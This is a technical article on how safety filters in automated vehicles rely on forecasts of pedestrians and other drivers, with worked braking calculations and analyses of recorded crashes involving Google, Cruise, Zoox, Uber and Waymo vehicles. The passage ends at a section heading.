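# When Safety Filters Rely on Learned Forecasts of Other Road Users: Recorded Failures and Worst-Case Alternatives

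## How a safety filter uses a forecast of other road users

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. In many of these systems, and in many mobile robots that work near people, a main planner chooses the intended path and speed, and a safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and changes it if it could lead to a collision. Engineers can then tune the planner for comfort and progress and leave collision avoidance to a smaller component that is easier to verify. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many designs and finds the same parts in all of them: a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback that could keep the vehicle safe, and a rule for replacing or adjusting the action when the test fails.

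A safety filter can protect against a wall using only the wall's position, but a pedestrian can move while the car is stopping. The filter therefore needs a forecast of where other road users may be over the next few seconds.

### From sensors to brakes

In each cycle, cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of road users with positions, headings and speeds, and a forecaster predicts how each will move in the near future. The main planner uses those forecasts to pick a path and speed. The safety filter checks this plan, and a controller converts whatever passes into steering, throttle and brake commands.

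The stages run at different rates. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) describes such a chain, built on a full-scale car and tested on a manoeuvre in which two cars, side by side, must swap lanes in a short distance. The planner, which relies on a predictive model of human driving, updated about 3 times a second. The controller, which includes the safety check, ran 100 times a second. At 12 m/s, a car travels about 4 m between plans and 12 cm between safety checks.

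Besides speed, they argue for a separate layer because the planner's model of people is probabilistic, so the planner cannot enforce anything with certainty, and because the model may capture dangerous but unlikely acts badly. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the filter itself needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the vehicle can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails.

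The simplest forecasters involve no learning and extend each road user's current speed and heading in a straight line. A learned forecaster is a model trained on recorded traffic, and it can pick up patterns that nobody programmed. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, use one named SMART, which works much as a language model does. At each step it assigns probabilities to a set of short movements for every road user, draws one for each, and feeds the result into the next step. Repeating the draws gives many possible futures. To save computing time, they keep only the K most likely movements at each step. This preserves the dominant behaviours, but a movement outside the top K cannot appear in any sampled future, however many samples the planner draws.

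A forecast is interaction-aware if it takes into account that other road users react to the vehicle, and the vehicle to them. In the older predict-then-plan arrangement, the forecast is finished before planning starts, so the forecast for a driver in the next lane is the same whether the vehicle moves toward that lane or stays in its own. Mustafa and colleagues instead compute a separate forecast for each candidate plan, but they warn that a planner using such forecasts may implicitly rely on everyone else yielding. Whether a forecast is interaction-aware does not depend on whether it is learned. For example, Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, obtain an interaction-aware forecast from a car-following formula with five parameters.

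### A pedestrian at the kerb

A car travels at 12 m/s (43 km/h). Its brakes take effect 0.3 s after the command and then slow it at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$12 \times 0.3 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 3.6 + 12 = 15.6\ \text{m}.$$

A pedestrian stands 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side of the strip of road that the car will cover.

If the forecast is "stays put", the filter does nothing, which is correct given that forecast because the car passes with 2 m to spare. Now suppose the pedestrian may walk towards the road at 2 m/s. They can be in the car's path after 1.0 s, and the car needs 1.67 s to reach them, so driving on could end in a collision. The car needs 15.6 m of the available 20 m to stop. It covers the remaining 4.4 m in about 0.37 s, so the filter must send the brake command within that time.

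The deadline falls well before the pedestrian reaches the car's path. If the filter waits until the pedestrian is in the path, at 1.0 s, the car has 8 m left and travels 3.6 m of that during the delay. It then crosses the pedestrian's line at about 9.5 m/s. Even if the filter commands braking at 0.5 s, 0.13 s late, the car still crosses that line at 4.4 m/s.

The 20 m distance determines when the car must brake, and the assumed maximum walking speed determines whether it must brake at all. If that maximum is below 1.2 m/s, then under that assumption the pedestrian cannot reach the car's path before the front of the car has passed, though they could still walk into its side. A modest error in the assumed speed can therefore keep the filter from braking.

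### Predictive filters

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) sorts safety filters into three families: predictive filters, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Each family uses the forecast at a different point.

A predictive filter allows an action only if a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, remains available afterwards. In the basic version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter simulates the planner's next action followed by the fallback. If this motion avoids every forbidden position and ends in a state that the vehicle can hold safely, such as standing still, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the vehicle carries out the fallback that the filter found to be clear in the previous cycle. By induction, the vehicle stays safe in every cycle if it starts in a state from which the fallback works.

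A more flexible version searches for the action closest to the planned one that still leaves a way out:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k \notin O_k,\quad x_H \in \Omega.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the vehicle $k$ steps ahead, $u_k$ is its action, $f$ is the model of how it moves, and $\Omega$ is a set of safe end states. The forecast is $O_k$, the states in which the vehicle would overlap another road user at step $k$. If the forecast is that the pedestrian stays put, $O_k$ is the same patch of kerb at every step and the constraint never restricts the car. If the forecast is that the pedestrian may walk at up to 2 m/s, the patch grows by 2 m a second in each direction and reaches the car's path at 1.0 s. For the next 0.37 s, the car can keep going and still stop before the patch. After that, the check fails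 and the car brakes.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) defines the filter as a function that takes the current state and the desired input from any planner or other control algorithm, and returns the input that the car will apply. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) run a filter of this family on robot arms beside people, at up to 1,000 checks a second. They pair each intended motion with a stopping motion along the same path. They assume limits on the person's speed and acceleration, and add allowances for sensor delay and measurement error. If a check fails, the arm executes the last stopping motion that passed.

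### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function compresses the question of safety into one number. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it, $h(x)$ is a smooth function of the state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. It must satisfy

$$\sup_{u \in U} \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

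for every state in the safe set, where $f(x,u)$ now gives the rate of change of the state and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the best rate of change of $h$ that any available action can achieve. The inequality lets $h$ fall while there is room, allows less and less of a fall as $h$ shrinks, and forbids any fall at zero. The filter then makes the smallest change to the planned action that respects this limit:

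$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

For many vehicle models this is a quadratic program, which a computer solves within one control cycle.

For the pedestrian, let $h$ be the distance to their line minus the stopping distance, so $h$ is 4.4 m at the start. Let $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the inequality requires braking at 3.3 m/s² immediately. With $\gamma = 5$, the car holds its speed for another 0.17 s and then brakes harder. The constant $\gamma$ therefore sets how early and how gently the filter brakes. If the pedestrian is forecast to stay at the kerb, there is no conflict point, so the filter does not brake for them whatever the value of $\gamma$.

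The forecast can also appear in the rate of change of $h$. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses $h = \|p_R - p_H\|^2 - R^2$, the squared distance between robot and human minus the square of a safety radius. Its time derivative is $2(p_R - p_H)\cdot(v_R - v_H)$. The robot controls its own velocity $v_R$, but the human's velocity $v_H$ has to come from a forecast.

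Quan and colleagues show that the forecast can determine whether a lane change is feasible. In their scenario, an obstacle appears in the car's lane and the only way out is a gap beside another vehicle. The lane change is infeasible if that vehicle is forecast to hold its speed, but feasible if it is forecast to slow for the car. To guard against a driver who reacts less than the formula implies, they treat the error in the forecast acceleration as a disturbance with a known maximum. This helps, but the engineers again fix that maximum beforehand, from an assumed range of driver behaviour.

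Designers of barrier filters make different assumptions about how pedestrians move. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) has one study in which the pedestrian walks at a constant heading and another in which they may turn adversarially at any rate up to a bound. *Can I join you?* (2026), on humanoid robots that join groups, leaves an unreliable velocity prediction out of the barrier, and so calls its filter an intervention that does not guarantee collision-free behaviour. More filters should probably be described the same way. Leaving out the other party's motion is still an assumption, because a barrier with no term for that motion is mathematically the same as one that forecasts no motion.

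### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The third family treats the encounter as a pursuit game. The car chooses actions to keep clear, and the calculation casts the other road user as an opponent who chooses actions to cause a collision. In the form that Hsu and colleagues give, extended to an unlimited horizon, the value of a state is

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

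The margin $g(x)$ is typically the distance to a collision, and is negative once one has happened. The car's action is $u$, the other road user's is $d$, and $f$ again gives the next state. For each action of the car, the inner minimum selects the reply that leaves the car worst off. The maximum then selects the action whose worst reply does the least harm. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the resulting state. $V(x)$ is therefore the smallest margin over all future time that the car can guarantee against any opponent whose actions stay in the set $D$.

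States with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. It is smaller than the set of states without a collision because it excludes states where a collision has become unavoidable, such as when a car is 10 m from someone who is about to step out. The simplest filter passes the planned action if $V$ stays at zero or above after the worst reply, and otherwise substitutes the maximising action. Leung and colleagues found this abrupt switch too crude for traffic. When $V$ drops below a small buffer, their controller keeps following the plan as closely as it can, using only actions that do not reduce $V$ under the worst reply.

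The forecast determines $D$, the list of things the other road user might do. If $D$ contains only standing still, the pedestrian never threatens the car. If $D$ contains walking at up to 2 m/s and the car can only brake, $V$ reaches zero in 0.37 s.

Leung and colleagues use their learned model of human drivers in the planner but keep it out of $D$. Their safety layer assumes the other car may do anything within the power, steering and friction limits of their own car. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, use a learned forecast to narrow $D$, because the full $D$ can leave a car in crowded traffic hardly able to move. They sort driving into six modes, such as a left turn or steady travel, each with its own narrow range of acceleration and turning. The computation takes hours even for five state variables, so they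 run it in advance and store one table per mode, plus one for the full physical range, and the forecast selects which table to use on the road.

Li and colleagues state that the probability of safety falls to the probability of the forecast times the probability that the forecast path belongs to the chosen mode, so two values of 0.9 give 0.81. In simulation, their narrower sets avoided close approaches almost as well as the full set, but the simulated human car followed the forecast exactly. The experiment therefore measures how much less cautious a filter can be when the forecast is perfect, but doesn't test what happens when it is imperfect.

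### One path, a distribution or a set

All three families accept forecasts of different forms, and the form matters at least as much as the family.

A forecast that gives a single path for each road user takes the least computation. It predicts one position for each moment, so the filter can only judge an action safe or unsafe. An engineer can add a fixed margin around the path, but the forecast doesn't indicate how wide that margin should be.

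A forecast can be a probability distribution over many possible paths. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* samples pedestrian movements from a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into plausible data) trained on recorded pedestrians, and adjusts the robot's caution according to the spread of the samples. A filter that uses such a forecast usually enforces a chance constraint, which requires the probability of staying clear of other road users to be at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the forecast gives a 2% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out and be hit. A filter with $\delta$ set to 5% drives on, while one with $\delta$ set to 1% brakes. At the 1% setting, the right decision depends on whether the true probability is 2% or 0.2%, but ordinary traffic data seldom contains the behaviour needed to estimate it. Hsu and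 colleagues add that a chance constraint permits some failures even when every assumption holds, which they find acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car.

A set-based forecast gives a reachable set: all positions the road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on speed, acceleration and behaviour. The pedestrian's 2 m/s is one such limit. The set does not include likelihoods, so the filter must handle every position in it, however unlikely, and a car that allows for every pedestrian stepping off every kerb will brake often. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

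Some filters combine a probabilistic forecast with a worst-case set. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a robot car that considers several hypotheses about a person crossing the road, such as that they are on foot or riding a Segway. Each hypothesis allows a different set of actions, with speeds across the road of up to 2 m/s on foot and up to 8 m/s on the Segway. The filter drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold and guards against any action the remaining hypotheses allow. Its worst case therefore depends on the probability estimates. Suppose the person in the running example is 10 m from the car's path. On foot they need 5 s to reach it, and by then the car has passed. On a Segway they need 1.25 s and arrive before the car does, but a filter that has wrongly dropped the Segway hypothesis would not brake for them.

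### What the guarantee depends on

Some safety filters carry no guarantee. Where a filter does come with a proof that it prevents collisions with other road users, the proof holds only if those road users act within what the forecast allows. Hsu and colleagues defend such methods against critics who think they promise absolute safety, arguing that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular failure will not occur. That is fair, but it means the conditions need to be checked, which is easy for a wall and harder for a person. The conditions for a person amount to a claim about human behaviour, and when the forecaster is learned, nobody has written that claim down.

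Hu's simulations give a rare measurement of what happens when a person's action falls outside the inferred set. In 20,000 trials with the filter running, this happened 475 times, and 338 of those trials ended unsafely. Across all trials, 438 ended unsafely. The filter therefore offered little protection when the set was wrong, with 71% of those trials ending unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of trials with a correct set. The simulated person was an adversary, trained to exploit the car and inclined to keep it uncertain, so 475 in 20,000 is not an estimate of how often real pedestrians would act outside the forecast. The 71% is more informative, though it also comes from a single scenario with a hostile opponent.

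A wrong forecast can cause harm in several ways. If it predicts that a pedestrian will stay put, the filter does not act. If it catches up after half a second, when the pedestrian is visibly walking, the filter acts too late. If it predicts that the pedestrian will continue across, the filter may wrongly steer the car behind them, into the spot where a startled person steps back. Versions of these failures have occurred in real crashes.

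### Distribution shift

Learned forecasters typically go wrong under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those in which it is used. A forecaster trained on city junctions in daylight may be used on a rural road at night. One trained before electric scooters became common may predict that a rider will move like a pedestrian. A closed lane, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a driver going the wrong way down a slip road can also break patterns that held throughout the training data.

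Li and colleagues derived their driving modes from data recorded at a T-junction and a roundabout. The mode for circulating in a roundabout, which has about twice the turning rate of an ordinary left turn, came almost entirely from the roundabout. If they had recorded only the junction, that mode would have had almost no data behind it. Their method has a catch-all that switches to the full physical range when an action fits no mode. But the method classifies the forecast movement, so the catch-all helps only if the forecast itself fits no mode. A forecaster trained without roundabout data could well predict an ordinary left turn with high confidence and be wrong.

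Rare behaviour causes forecasting errors even without a shift. A model can do well on average across a dataset yet badly on the few pedestrians in it who dart out. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) tested leading forecasters on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and found that they did significantly worse in its harder scenes. Some of the worst errors led to predicted collisions even when the model had the map.

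The filter can itself add to the distribution shift. Römer and colleagues observed this with robot arms trained on human demonstrations. On three simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 91% of the time without a filter. A barrier filter that pushed the arm off its path, into positions absent from the demonstrations, cut that to 4%. Their own filter, which only slows or stops the arm along its intended path, kept it at around 70%. These figures concern the robot's own learned policy and should not be applied to traffic, but the same mechanism plausibly affects traffic forecasts too. A car that brakes hard where human drivers would not creates situations that recordings of human drivers seldom contain, and the forecaster must then predict what the driver behind will do.

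An average error rate also understates the harm that distribution shift does in a safety filter. The filter has little to do in ordinary traffic, which the planner can handle. It matters in the few seconds when another road user does something the planner's forecast left out, and if the filter uses the same forecast, it won't account for that behavior either.

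## Crashes in which the forecast was wrong

Manufacturers and crash investigators have described errors like these in public files, but a reader often has to dig them out. A file may establish only that a car hit something, and a wrong forecast is one of several possible reasons. Four questions help to separate it from the others:

1. Did the vehicle detect the road user, and how long before the collision?
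2. What did it forecast that the road user would do?
3. What did the main planner or the safety layer do with that forecast?
4. Would another forecast, with everything else unchanged, have averted the crash?

The last question matters most to an engineer and is the hardest to answer. To answer it fairly, an investigator has to consider only forecasts that the software could have made from what its sensors had already measured, early enough to help. In the kerb example, a correct forecast that arrives after 0.5 s is too late. The investigator also has to work out how the rest of the software would have responded to the new forecast, because a planner designed to withhold braking will do so even when the forecast is correct.

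Most of the files are recall reports, in which a manufacturer describes a safety defect to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The manufacturer can leave much of the form empty, and three of the five recall reports discussed below list the cause only as "NR", for "not reported". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates far fewer crashes but can publish a vehicle's recorded data second by second.

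None of the five recall reports states whether the forecaster was learned, hand-written or a mixture of the two, and only one mentions a separate safety component. The reports are therefore good evidence that wrong forecasts contribute to crashes, but they provide little evidence about learned forecasters in particular.

### Misjudged intentions

In 2016, a Lexus run by Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, pulled out in front of a bus. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* reports that the Lexus had to move left within a wide right-hand lane to get around an obstruction. It was moving at 2 mph when its front left wing struck the side of the bus, which was going straight ahead at 15 mph.

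Chris Urmson, who headed the project, told the Associated Press that the car had seen and tracked the bus, but "we thought the bus was going to slow down". The planner acted on that forecast. If the forecast had allowed for the bus keeping its speed, the Lexus could have waited, since at 2 mph a car with the same brakes as in the kerb example stops in about 0.3 m.

Predicting that the bus would continue straight at its current speed would probably have been enough to prevent this collision. Expecting it to yield required an interaction-aware forecast and carried the risk that Mustafa and colleagues warn of. The test driver could have intervened, but DW reports that the driver also expected the bus to yield, and a human supervisor offers little protection against a forecast the supervisor shares.

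In June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic, with no signal to hold that traffic back. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software forecast that the oncoming car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, and a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver then left the turn lane, went straight instead of turning, and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

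Cruise argued that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn. The speed pointed the other way. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a turn with a radius of 10 m requires a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{17.9^2}{10} \approx 32\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. To turn at a still brisk 7 m/s², the driver would first have had to slow to about 19 mph. Cruise published neither the radius nor the distance between the cars, so a late, hard slowdown may still have been possible. But a forecaster that gives the lane much more weight than the speed will be confident here for a poor reason.

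Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million. The larger problem is that the count includes every left turn, and presumably most of them involved no speeding car in the turn lane, so a forecaster could fail every time such a car appeared and still produce this record.

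After the crash, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars drove. It brought the turns back gradually after a software update on 6 July, which it installed on all 80 affected vehicles. The update improved forecasting "among other things", and Cruise determined that a car with the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. This is some evidence that a better forecast would have helped, but it comes from the company and doesn't separate the effect of better forecasting from that of the other changes.

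The police had put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of the filing, adds that NHTSA suggested informing the public through a recall notice, and that Cruise agreed partly in deference to the agency. The recall is therefore weak evidence that Cruise considered the software defective.

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuring anyone. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that when a car crept out of a driveway at right angles to the road, a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would carry on into its lane. The robotaxi could then plan a path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time if the car stopped instead.

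The recall report doesn't describe the robotaxi's movements, but Goytia (2025), in *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash*, reports that it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the other car. The other driver stopped to let the robotaxi by and stayed in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi was heading toward the stopped car. It braked hard, but too late to avoid a crash.

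Zoox did not explain why the speed mattered. The forecaster may have been wrong only above 40 mph, or it may also have been wrong at lower speeds, where the robotaxi still had room to recover. The second explanation seems more likely because, with the brakes of the kerb example, a car needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph and 14 m from 25 mph. If so, a test at lower speeds that counted only collisions would have missed the error.

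Two days after the crash, Zoox applied the threshold and resumed driverless operation in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph, while keeping its vehicles off the faster Las Vegas routes. By 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles. Zoox didn't specify in its description of the remedy whether the update changed the forecaster, the planner or both.

### A pessimistic forecast is not a worst-case set

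Cruise's and Zoox's software each forecast a conflict that never happened. Each vehicle guarded against one dangerous movement and left itself exposed to another, so the crashes don't show that the forecasts were too cautious or that a less pessimistic forecaster would have been safer.

Let $m(u,d)$ be the smallest gap between the two vehicles if the robotaxi takes action $u$ and the other driver takes action $d$, with a negative value for a collision. A planner that relies on a single forecast $\hat d$ solves

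$$\max_u\ m(u,\hat d),$$

while a planner that guards against every action in a set $D$ solves

$$\max_u\ \min_{d\in D}\ m(u,d).$$

In a simplified version of the Las Vegas encounter, with invented distances, steering right leaves a 2 m gap if the other car pulls out but causes a collision if it stops. Braking early and staying in lane leaves 1 m in either case. Steering right is therefore the best action if the only forecast is that the other car pulls out, but braking is best if the set of forecasts also includes stopping.

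The worst thing the other driver can do is pull out if the robotaxi holds its speed and lane, but stop if the robotaxi steers behind them. A single forecast made before the robotaxi chooses its action therefore cannot represent the worst case, however pessimistic it is. A probability distribution doesn't necessarily solve this either. If it puts 99% on pulling out, a filter that tolerates a 5% risk of collision still accepts the steer to the right. The confidence of Zoox's forecast therefore contributed to the crash as much as its content did.

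In the Cruise case, a worst-case set for the oncoming car would have included both turning right and going straight. Once the Cruise car was partway through its turn, stopping was dangerous if the other car went straight, while continuing was dangerous if it turned. Cruise itself described a choice between two risks. If no action was safe against both movements by then, the safety filter needed to act before the turn began. A set-based filter could have delayed the turn if the oncoming car was already in view, but Cruise didn't publish when its sensors first detected that car.

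The same case shows that a standstill is not always a safe end state, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction may be in another driver's path.

Guarding against both movements also means braking more often. A month before the Las Vegas crash, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for unexpected hard braking, according to Goytia.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

In these cases the software correctly classified the road user but wrongly predicted what they would do. Software can also lack a usable model of the road user, and the best-documented example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A modified Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk.

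The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 s before impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records how the software labelled her from then on, and what it forecast:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the SUV's left |
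| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software forecast a road user's path from its label and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The label supplied a goal, so the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history, including the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

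Classifying the woman as a pedestrian would not have guaranteed a correct forecast. Uber's system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and NTSB investigators concluded that its design did not consider jaywalking. The system could still forecast a midblock crossing from measured velocity, but only for someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

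The design NTSB describes looks more like a set of rules than a trained model, so the Tempe crash is not clear evidence against learned forecasters. But a learned forecaster could easily have the same weakness. One that takes a label and a track as inputs will also go wrong if the label is unstable and the track restarts each time the label changes.

Another forecast would very probably have helped. She was walking across the road throughout, and extending her successive positions would have carried her into the SUV's lane. The SUV also had time to act on such a forecast. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 s to develop. From 20 m/s, about 45 mph, stopping within those limits takes roughly

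$$\Big(20\times1.4-\frac{5\times1.4^3}{6}\Big)+\frac{(20-4.9)^2}{2\times7}\approx 25.7+16.3=42\ \text{m}.$$

The first term is the distance covered while the braking builds up, during which the car loses 4.9 m/s, and the second is the distance covered at full braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.2 s before the collision. The software first placed her fully in the SUV's path 1.2 s before the collision, a second too late for the SUV to stop.

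The planner then failed to act promptly on the forecast it did have. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that could be resolved only by exceeding its braking limits. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After that second, the software checked whether permitted braking could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

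The SUV hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at 1.2 s, up to the same 7 m/s² but with the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph by a rough calculation. The wrong forecast thus left the SUV unable to stop in time, and the braking logic prevented a large part of the speed reduction that was still possible.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was a more independent safety layer, but Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between competing commands. The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that disabling the Volvo system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed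 a layer of redundancy.

The NTSB's official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. A search of official probable causes for forecasting errors would therefore miss this case, even though the investigators found that Uber had not adequately managed its software's inability to predict the pedestrian's path.

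Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an impact and reactivated several Volvo systems. When Uber reran the sensor data with a September 2018 version, the software correctly classified the pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 s before that time. The rerun suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash. But the new software changed the classification as well as the forecast, so the rerun can't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

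### Vehicles that did not move like vehicles

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car. The car at first perceived both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, and the car began to slow too late.

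The car hit the rear section of the bus. Although that section was directly ahead, the software relied on the expected behaviour of the front section, which was no longer in view. A forecast based on the rear section's measured motion would probably have triggered braking sooner. A worst-case set would have included hard braking by the bus from the moment it pulled out, so the car would have kept a larger gap.

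Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven on earlier versions would have offered no assurance about it. Cruise removed the fault two days after the crash with an update for all 300 affected vehicles. It entered only "NR" in the cause field, although it attributed the collision to a forecasting issue elsewhere in the same document. An assessor should read the description and the chronology before concluding that a manufacturer gave no cause.

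On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. The tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. It was driving in a central turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind and struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car struck the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way.

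Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted. The software may have forecast that the pickup would travel in the direction suggested by its wheels or body, and so leave the lane. If so, a different forecast would have prevented both collisions, because the pickup was already partly in the lane and the cars only needed to slow down behind it.

A set-based forecast could fail here too. Engineers often compute a vehicle's reachable set from a model in which the wheels roll without sliding sideways. A pickup dragged at an angle breaks that assumption, so its true position could fall outside the set. A cruder set, which limits only speed and allows movement in any direction, would contain it. A set-based filter could also fail in a case like the Tempe crash if it chose its worst-case limits by label. If it assumed that objects labelled "other" don't move, the set for a pedestrian with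 that label would contain only the pedestrian's current position.

The second contact matters more than its low severity suggests because every car in a fleet may run the same forecaster, so a situation that one car's forecaster mispredicts will tend to be mispredicted by the next car's too. Once the pickup was on the road among several Waymo cars, the chance of a second collision was no longer small, although Waymo may well be right that such encounters are exceptionally rare. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

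### A child hidden by stopped cars

A vehicle may hit a pedestrian who appears suddenly because it had nobody to forecast, rather than because its forecast was wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without occupants struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

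Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. No public evidence suggests that the software then misjudged her movement, so the crash is better classified as one involving a hidden pedestrian than as a forecasting failure.

The engineering question is how fast the car should have approached a row of gaps from which a child might run. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If braking reduced the car from 17 to 6 mph over the available distance, the same braking over the same distance would have brought it to a complete stop from

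$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\ \text{mph}.$$

A car travelling at 15 mph would thus have stopped just short of her if she had come into view at the same distance. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car's approach speed was legal there, but driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision.

Waymo compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver and calculated that the human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison helps judge how quickly the car reacted. But it appears to put the human in the same situation as the car at the moment the child emerges, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

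NHTSA is investigating that earlier stage. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the investigation, the agency asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of other children. It does not allege a forecasting fault. In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

NHTSA later asked Waymo for the material needed to answer the four questions, including a rendering of the predicted trajectories of relevant road users beside the car's planned paths. It also asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions and identify the causal factors. The spaces for these answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

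### A recall that does not identify the cause

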